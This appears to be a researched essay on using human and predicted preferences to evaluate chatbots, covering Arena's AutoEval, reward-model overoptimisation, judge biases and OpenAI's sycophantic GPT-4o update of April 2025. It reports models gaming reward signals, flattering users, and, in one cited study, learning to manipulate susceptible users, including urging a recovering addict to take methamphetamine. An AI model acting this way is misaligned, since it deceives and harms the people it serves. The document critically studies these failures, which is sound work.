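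The baseline was a small language model given only a simple prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues say it was Llama 3.1 8B, but Butenko attributes the same scores to GPT-4.1-nano. The last row of the table gives the share of the most common verdict in the 99 practice pairs that entrants received with the answers. Andresen, Hyrve and Løvaas (2025) counted these verdicts in *Predicting Human Preferences using a Multi-head BERT Classifier*.

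| System | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbaNexAI (winner) | 45.9% | 30.3% | 75.2% | 94.2% | 39.4% | 57.0% |
| FHS (late entry) | 51.1% | 44.4% | 80.5% | 83.3% | 10.1% | 53.9% |
| UTK | 40.0% | 33.0% | 38.6% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Baseline | 33.8% | 29.2% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 49.6% | 29.7% |
| Random | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
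| Most common verdict, practice pairs | 67.7% | 51.5% | 85.9% | 97.0% | 56.6% | 71.7% |

The winner scored 94% on safety, but "both are good" was the right answer for 97% of the practice pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would probably have done about as well. The baseline did badly on safety and truthfulness, and Andresen and colleagues suspected that it kept picking one of the pair as better when annotators saw no difference.

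Their own system, FHS, is an even clearer warning. They had no suitable training data for naturalness, so they labelled reply A as the more natural one in every training example. The system then answered "A" for every practice pair. If it did the same in the contest, it achieved the best naturalness score of any entrant by giving the same answer regardless of what the replies said.

Larger models might have done better. Almanza-Gonzalez, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Human Preferences and Explanation Generation with LLM*, describe the winning system, which gave a one-billion-parameter model summaries of similar examples that had already been judged. In their own tests, a 70-billion-parameter model reached 73% accuracy when it saw four similar examples, compared with 57% for the one-billion-parameter model. But always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 72%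 on the practice pairs, so even 73% is not strong evidence that the larger model could predict people's choices.

The contest is also too old to show what the best current models can do. More recently, in *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They also had language models write answers meant to be more or less popular. The models added more explicit reasoning when aiming for popularity, but on the real sites popularity was more closely associated with emotion and memorable phrasing. A rule learned from the models' answers picked the most popular of four real answers about 25% of the time, no better than chance. Votes on these sites also depend on who happens to see an answer, and writing for popularity is a different task from judging replies, but the result suggests that models can be wrong about what people like.

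### What a simulated panel has to prove

A developer who wants to replace a real panel with a simulated one should test it on the kind of judgement it will make in use. Good results on political surveys are weak evidence that it can predict how people will choose between two wedding speeches. The test should use people, prompts and chatbots that played no part in building the simulation. It should also use newly collected answers, because the model's training data may include published survey results.

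The simulation should then beat simple rules, such as always giving the most common verdict or each person's own usual answer. The developer should also have some of the real people repeat their judgements, and compare how widely the real and simulated verdicts vary. Errors should be checked separately for each group whose views matter, because a simulation that is right on average may still be badly wrong about one group, such as pensioners.

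Adding more simulated people won't fix an error they all share. Suppose 48% of real people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, but the simulation overstates A's support by five points. With 10,000 simulated people, the result will be about 53%, with a margin of error of about one point. The result will look precise but favour the wrong chatbot, because all the simulated people come from the same language model and share its bias. A reward model trained on votes can have the same problem, although it isn't meant to represent individuals.

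The developer can correct the bias by keeping some real people. Suppose 500 people judge the replies and the developer also simulates each of them. If the simulations favour A by five points more than the people do, the developer subtracts about five points from the result for the large simulated panel. This is a sensible way to use a simulation, but how much it saves depends on how well the simulation predicts individual verdicts. With the best weighting and an unlimited number of simulated people,

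equivalent number of real people = real people / (1 − correlation²)

The average correlation for the digital twins was 0.2. At that level, 500 real people combined with any number of simulated ones are worth about 521 real people, so the developer would do better to recruit another 21. With a correlation of 0.8, the same combination would be worth about 1,390 real people, and the simulation would be well worth having.

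## Arena's AutoEval: replacing voters with a reward model

Arena normally needs days to collect enough votes to score a new chatbot reliably. On 30 July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which instead uses votes predicted by a reward model trained on millions of real votes.

### From a prompt to a provisional score

AutoEval scores a new chatbot in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from recent battles, each with a reply that another chatbot gave.
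2. The new chatbot writes its own reply to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores both replies and converts the difference into the probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. Arena's usual ranking method combines these predicted votes with people's votes on the other chatbots.

Each predicted vote is split between the two chatbots. If the new chatbot's reply to the café owner scores 1.4 and its rival's scores 1.0, the difference of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% probability that the new chatbot wins, so it gets 0.6 of a win and the rival gets 0.4. The whole process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

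Arena says its text reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models prompted to act as judges. In the announcement, Arena doesn't give the model's accuracy or say whether the 8–10% means percentage points.

To test the whole system, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score chatbots released later. The correlation between the predicted ranking and the ranking from live votes was above 0.98, and most predicted scores fell well within the live scores' margins of error. When AutoEval compared pairs drawn from more than 40 models, it picked the better one over 90% of the time if their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time if they differed by more than 15. These differences are small, since a chatbot that leads by 10 points wins only about 51.4% of votes.

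### Why rough predictions can rank chatbots well

Suppose voters prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 55% of the time. A predictor matches each vote 70% of the time, and its mistakes are equally likely in either direction. A's predicted share is then

0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52%

A is still ahead, though by less. With 100 predicted votes, random variation would leave A ahead only about 66% of the time, but with 10,000, A would almost always be ahead.

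The smaller lead would matter in AutoEval because only the new chatbot's votes are predicted. A strong new chatbot would score too low against rivals that people had judged. Fractional votes solve this if they are well calibrated, meaning that replies given a 60% chance of winning do win 60% of the time. The average prediction then matches the average vote, even though many individual votes remain unpredictable.

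Now suppose the predictor also overrates long replies, and B's replies are longer. If this shifts three percentage points from A to B, A's share falls to 49%, and B takes the lead. As with a simulated panel, random mistakes cancel out as votes accumulate, but mistakes that favour one chatbot don't.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and language-model judges on 16,038 Arena votes covering 20 chatbots. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 65.7% of the votes that picked a winner, and its ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the voters' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a different prompt, matched 65.3%, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.85, probably because more of its mistakes favoured particular chatbots.

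In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five newer models judge 4,000 Arena battles between nine chatbots (36 pairs). The last column below follows from the rank correlations they report.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Pairs ranked in the opposite order to voters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
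| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Han and Kim also looked at 23 pairs in which voters clearly preferred one chatbot. Flash-Lite and Haiku each reliably identified the voters' favourite in 22 of them with only 25 verdicts per pair. Human votes were noisier, and eight of the pairs needed 50 or more. Luna failed to identify the favourite reliably in 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. A machine's verdict can therefore be more informative than one person's vote if the machine shares the voters' tastes, and nearly useless if it doesn't. The two larger Claude models may still be better judges of quality than Haiku, since the study measured only how closely each judge matched Arena's voters.

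Arena's test of AutoEval is encouraging because the reward model was not trained on any votes on the chatbots it scored. But Arena was testing its own product, and a correlation across many chatbots can be high simply because some are much better than others. Arena also says that voters' tastes change, so the reward model needs regular retraining. The test covered chatbots released before AutoEval was public, when their developers had no reason to tune them to it.

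### What happens when a predictor becomes a target

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can fit people's choices well and still be a bad target for training. Training changes a chatbot's replies, so the reward model has to score replies unlike those it learned from.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot writes a good reply (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the good reply above the mediocre one, but it gives the bad reply the highest score.

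Suppose a developer has the chatbot write several replies and sends the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. With one reply, the average quality is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because the reward model usually picks the good reply. With 100, it falls to 0.47, because 87% of the time at least one of them is the bad reply.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Asking people to judge so many replies would have cost too much, so they used a reward model in place of the people:

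1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a chatbot's replies for the proxy's score and checked what happened to the gold score.

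At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the replies have moved from what the chatbot would originally have written. α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. For best-of-n, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

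| Replies to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Penalising movement away from the original chatbot, as InstructGPT's training also did, had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't produce a better gold score for the same amount of movement, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

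Random error alone can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy's score were the true score plus bell-shaped noise of equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real, so quality would improve more slowly than the proxy suggested but never get worse. Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring replies, as in the example with the rare bad reply.

The gold model stood in for people, but it came from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies and its scoring never changed. The experiment therefore shows the general pattern of the problem better than its likely size with human judges.

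### What later work adds

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods have the same problem. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality, and they followed a curve like the one Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for reply length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and notes that quality can start to fall before the chatbot has gone through its training data once.

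*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a simple rule for how much extra data helps, which Gao and colleagues could not find. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, prompts from Arena and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain in gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

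The researchers' theory also gives a rule for how far to optimise. The best limit on the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only a little more optimisation. But they have tested this rule only by selecting or reweighting replies that a fixed chatbot had already written, not with human preferences or by training a chatbot.

This matters for AutoEval because developers can train their own reward model on the votes Arena has published, then optimise for something similar to what Arena's model rewards. On 2 October 2026, Arena described a method for training image generators that uses 5 million Arena votes and explicit written standards. The method raised one open model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on the live image leaderboard, so training on predicted preferences can produce results that actual voters like, at least up to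 a point. The written standards may have helped prevent overoptimisation, but the announcement's summary doesn't separate their effect from that of the votes.

If AutoEval used a similar reward model, it would probably overrate such a generator, because the generator would have learned to produce images that both models score highly, including some that they score too highly. People's votes can reveal this, so Arena's policy of updating AutoEval scores with real votes is an important safeguard. Arena could also publish the difference between each developer's predicted and final scores. If one developer's predicted scores were repeatedly too high, that would be a warning sign.

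A developer can overoptimise for predicted votes without training on them, by using them to choose between versions of a chatbot. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the best models from a large pool before testing them with people. This saves money, but it is best-of-n applied to whole chatbots. With 200 versions, the top scorer is likely to be good, but its predicted score is also likely to be too high. A developer could reduce the risk by testing the top ten with people instead of only the top one.

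### Language-model judges

The main alternative to a trained reward model is a language-model judge. Zheng and colleagues made the method popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They warned that judges might favour their own replies, longer replies and replies shown in a certain position.

Length bias remains a problem. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that two of the language models it tested as judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer replies to research questions, while Skywork, a trained reward model, hardly favoured them. This is some evidence for AutoEval's approach, but it comes from a single reward model.

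AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares each chatbot with a fixed rival, corrects for length much as Arena's style control does. It fits a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts from the chatbot, the prompt and the difference in length, then uses it to estimate how often the chatbot would win if both replies were the same length. The correction made AlpacaEval's rankings more like Arena's. Like style control, it also lowers the score of a chatbot whose replies are long for good reasons.

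The choice of opponent also affects the result. Arena-Hard-Auto, which LMSYS (2024) introduced as a sharper alternative to MT-Bench, compares every chatbot with a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. If two chatbots beat a weak opponent 98% and 99% of the time on 500 prompts, the gap could be due to chance. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better chatbot would beat the other 67% of the time in a direct comparison, a difference that would be clear from 500 prompts. The same problem arises when the opponent is so strong that both chatbots almost always lose. Changing the judge can affect the result even more. On the Arena-Hard leaderboard in May 2026, Gemini 2.5 won 79% of its comparisons with one judge and 49% with another, and dropped from second place to eighth.

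Self-preference is harder to correct, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own replies. One solution is to compare the judge's choices with people's. Arena reported in September 2026 that language-model judges chose their own replies 70% more often than voters chose them. If voters chose a model's replies 40% of the time, that would mean the model chose them 68% of the time.

Another solution is to use replies of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that stronger models often had a larger self-preference. Replacing an old judge with a more capable one may therefore make this bias worse. The method requires establishing that the replies are equally good, which is difficult for open-ended requests.

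Part of the cause may be that models can recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* trained models to get better or worse at this, and the better they became, the more they favoured their own replies. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favoured "student" models trained on data from the judge or a related model. This is harder to avoid than ordinary self-preference, since many developers train on text from other companies' chatbots and don't say which.

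Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In an Arena analysis that Han and Kim describe, twelve models judged 1,460 battles. When all twelve chose the same reply, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some voters may have had unusual tastes or missed an error, so the figure doesn't prove the judges were wrong. In Han and Kim's own study, Haiku and Flash-Lite, which come from different companies, each reached one wrong conclusion out of 23, the same one.

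Training a model on human choices seems to work better than pooling the verdicts of prompted judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbots' replies, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on human preferences predicted people's choices better than a majority vote of eight such judges. This supports Arena's claim that its reward model beats much larger general models. But in an earlier test by Frick and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched slightly more Arena votes than the best trained reward model.

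### Testing the reward models themselves

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models give the highest score to the right reply. Most of the 1,865 prompts come from real users and are paired with one correct reply and three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25% on those. The test covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The best model in the original results, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 80%.

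RewardBench 2 scores closely tracked how well reward models chose between replies, but were a poor guide to how well they worked in training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to questions from other tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. They also trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse chatbots, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similar results. Some high scorers did badly because they had started from a different base model than the chatbot being trained. A developer who downloaded the top reward model could therefore end up with a worse chatbot than one who chose a lower-scoring reward model with the same base model as the chatbot.

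Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations tested directly whether people liked chatbots trained with reward models. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model scored 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and they trained its copy to favour the highest-scoring reply over a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Arena's visitors then cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies and three models without this training.

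The copies scored between 1,172 and 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original. Five scored higher than the original and four slightly lower, within the margin of error. The two highest-scoring copies were trained with reward models called Athene, which Frick had helped to build, though Arena's visitors didn't know which reward model was used to train each copy.

The best predictor of a copy's score was how often its reward model matched individual votes. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers focused on each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because training exploits weak spots. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 chatbots barely predicted its copy's score. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, correlated negatively with the results for these nine.

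This is probably because ranking chatbots and training one require different abilities. A reward model could rank chatbots well by recognising the style of a popular one and scoring all its replies highly. That would be no use in training, where the reward model has to choose between replies from the same chatbot. AutoEval's correlation of 0.98 is the kind of result that failed to predict training success, so it is little evidence that the same reward model would be safe to train against. However, the finding covers only nine reward models and one training method, which is too few to be conclusive.

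### Whose values a reward model carries

A reward model trained on Arena's votes learns the preferences of the people who happen to vote there. If many of them like the warm reply to the café owner, the model will score warmth highly for everyone. It also learns from votes in which people missed factual errors, so Arena's separate fact check is still needed.

AutoEval's fractional votes record how divided voters are, though not who is on which side. But a developer who trains a chatbot on the reward model's scores will push it towards the majority's choice every time, so the chatbot can end up consistently answering in a way that only a small majority of voters prefer.

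Voters aren't the only influence on a reward model, which usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a lot of other text. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same preferences and found that the choice of base strongly affected the results in some areas. For example, those based on Qwen were especially good at mathematics. This shows that abilities carry over from the base model. Attitudes probably do too, but the experiment didn't test that. Language-model judges do have leanings that voters don't share. All five of Han and Kim's judges rated chatbots from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did, although the study doesn't show whether the reason was values, style or quality.

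Part of RewardBench 2 suggests a way to measure such leanings. It includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and penalises a reward model that scores red much higher than green. An evaluator could test values in the same way, by comparing a reply that advises the café owner to follow his ambition with one that advises him to put his family's security first. Both replies would contain the same facts and have about the same length and tone. If the reward model consistently scored one kind of advice higher, the evaluator could compare its scores with the votes of different groups of people. Repeating the test with reward models built from several base models but trained on the same votes would show how much of the preference came from the voters.

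## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval as a measure of quality

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on its users' approval. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users in a trial before the launch had apparently liked the update, so the episode is a good test of the idea that the best reply is the one people prefer.

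### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI published two accounts. Willison called the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ["relatively thin"]. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and explains the training and testing in much more detail. Willison compared it to a good report on a service outage.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

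Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the combination could still go wrong, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest warning to the café owner at 0.8 and praise at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores the warning at 0.5 and the praise at 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 25% of the weight, the warning scores about 0.73 and the praise 0.60. Now suppose a second change moves another 25% of the weight from the main signal to a new signal that gives the same scores as the thumbs signal. With either change alone, the warning still scores higher, but with both, the warning scores 0.65 and the praise 0.70.

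Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model partly to get good thumbs ratings, so those ratings were a poor independent check.

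None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some employees who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good test results and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

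OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and to list known limitations when it announced updates.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

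OpenAI could establish from its own records what it had changed, what the test results were and why it released the update. Outsiders have to trust its account, but the account is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

The cause is less certain. OpenAI first said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In its second account, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed together. It believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. It had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

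OpenAI could have tested whether thumbs-ups made ChatGPT sycophantic by training the update again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such an experiment, the weight given to the thumbs signal or the size of the A/B result. The explanation is popular and plausible, but OpenAI didn't prove it.

### How strongly people reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for the same tendency in the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. They described each pair of replies by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected annotators' choices when the others stayed the same. Annotators somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful ones. In another test, both people and reward models sometimes chose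 a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim. It examined Arena votes, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. If the café owner correctly says that rent is his biggest fixed cost, raters are right to prefer a reply that agrees with him.

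So ordinary preference data favours agreement only modestly and unevenly. A modest preference can still matter, because training reinforces it repeatedly, and overoptimisation can turn a small error in the reward into a large one in the replies.

People who sincerely want the truth can also reward errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive replies. Annotators missed factual errors in the assertive replies that careful checking would have found. If a chatbot confidently tells the café owner that most village cafés break even within a year, he may approve because the reply sounds well informed. Asking him to vote for accuracy wouldn't help, because he thinks he is already doing so.

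*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, each with a different personality. One had no special instructions, an "objective" one had to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, and two sycophantic ones had to support the user, either gently or strongly. The researchers measured how often each version ended up with the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it from 1 to 5.

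| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Gently sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version kept to the truth best but got the worst ratings. The raters were discussing questions without right answers, though, so they weren't choosing falsehood over truth. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, and participants may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed. Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral.

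An average can also hide a serious problem that affects only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. In one example, a model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his week.

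If manipulation raises approval from 50% to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users and changes nothing for the others, average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, and an A/B test shows a small improvement. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, but the experiment shows why a test that measures only average approval could miss the manipulation, as could trying a few ordinary conversations by hand.

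### What flattering advice does to people who like it

This matters because flattery can do harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested its effects on people who were in a conflict with someone else. The preprint reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum. Readers there had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had defended the poster. Participants read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and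 morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of the approving replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
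| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving advice. A warm or machine-like tone made no significant difference to how participants judged themselves, and neither did telling them that a human had written the advice.

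These are substantial effects from one short exchange, and people gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise. But the experiments compared approval with condemnation and, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, had no neutral version, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. In the live experiment, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some of them may have had good reason to feel right and not apologise.

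A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot each had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 out of 7 against 5.70), though they spent about as much time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot did.

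That null result suggests that condemnation may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found. Blaming someone else is different from being unwilling to apologise, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The safest reading is that flattering advice can do some harm to ordinary users, but we don't yet know how much worse it is than neutral advice.

People do seem to like sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A tester who asked only which chatbot people wanted to continue with would have missed this difference.

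### Why users' preferences deserve respect

The café owner knows things about himself that no tester knows, such as how much he hates his present job and what he would give up to leave it. Overruling his choice replaces his judgement with a stranger's. It is also unclear who would judge better, since OpenAI's uneasy testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong with the model. A company that lets a few employees overrule its users might block a flattering model, but it might later block a model for expressing unfashionable opinions.

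This defence is that even if people sometimes choose badly, nobody else can be trusted to choose better for them. The April episode gives it some support, because users complained about the update after its release, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. On this view, the company measured preferences too early and too narrowly, and should measure them better.

I find the defence weaker where people misunderstand what they are choosing.

 

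In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest. When people choose a reply because they believe it is an honest assessment, counting their votes as votes for flattery misrepresents their judgement.

### Asking what people would prefer if they knew more

One alternative is to measure informed or considered preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates the preferences that people's behaviour reveals from those they would have if they were informed and thinking clearly. Evaluators who use the second kind still defer to the user's judgement, but as it would be under those conditions.

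A tester could have people choose between two replies, show them a check of the facts in each, and ask them to choose again. Suppose 60% first prefer the reply that praises the café plan, but only 35% do after learning that the owner would need a third of the village to come in every day. The tester would report both figures, because the 25-point drop shows how much of the support for that reply depended on people overlooking this problem.

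Information given to raters has to be specific. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends. Given the margins of error, a small benefit is still possible. A tester who relied on general warnings could therefore get more sceptical ratings from people who were just as influenced by the flattery.

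Someone also has to choose the information, and people shown a list of failed cafés would vote differently from people shown a list of successful ones. Waiting to ask people for their verdict avoids that choice, but a bad plan sometimes works by luck. Later approval is also weak evidence if the chatbot has changed what the person wants in the meantime.

### Measuring what is good for people

A tester could measure people's interests instead of their approval, by following users for weeks or months and comparing their savings, health or relationships with those of people who used a different chatbot. The three-week trial is a small example. OpenAI promised in its first account to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement, but a person can be satisfied for a long time with advice that harms them.

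Trials like this are slow, and a new model may replace the old one before the results arrive. Researchers also have to decide what is good for people. Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to repair a relationship as a good sign, which it probably is for most quarrels, but it could be a very bad sign for someone whose partner is violent. Similarly, the café owner might think that two years of running his own café were worth the money he lost, but a tester who counted only his savings would record a failure.

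### Holding the chatbot to the standards of its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards appropriate to an assistant. A machine can learn those standards from people's choices, but matching the choices is no longer the goal. We judge accountants similarly. A client's complaint is a reason to look at the accounts, but an accountant who hides a loss has done the job badly even if the client is delighted.

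OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it.

Some useful tests don't require the tester to know the right answer. A tester can submit the same work twice and mention in only one submission that the user really likes it. When Naveed and Fain did this, the ordinary model gave warmer feedback to the work the user liked in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and the objective version did so in 65.2%. A tester can also describe a conflict from each side in turn, since a chatbot that always sides with the speaker is no use as an adviser, whoever is right. The ordinary model told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 24.6% of cases, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 62.7%.

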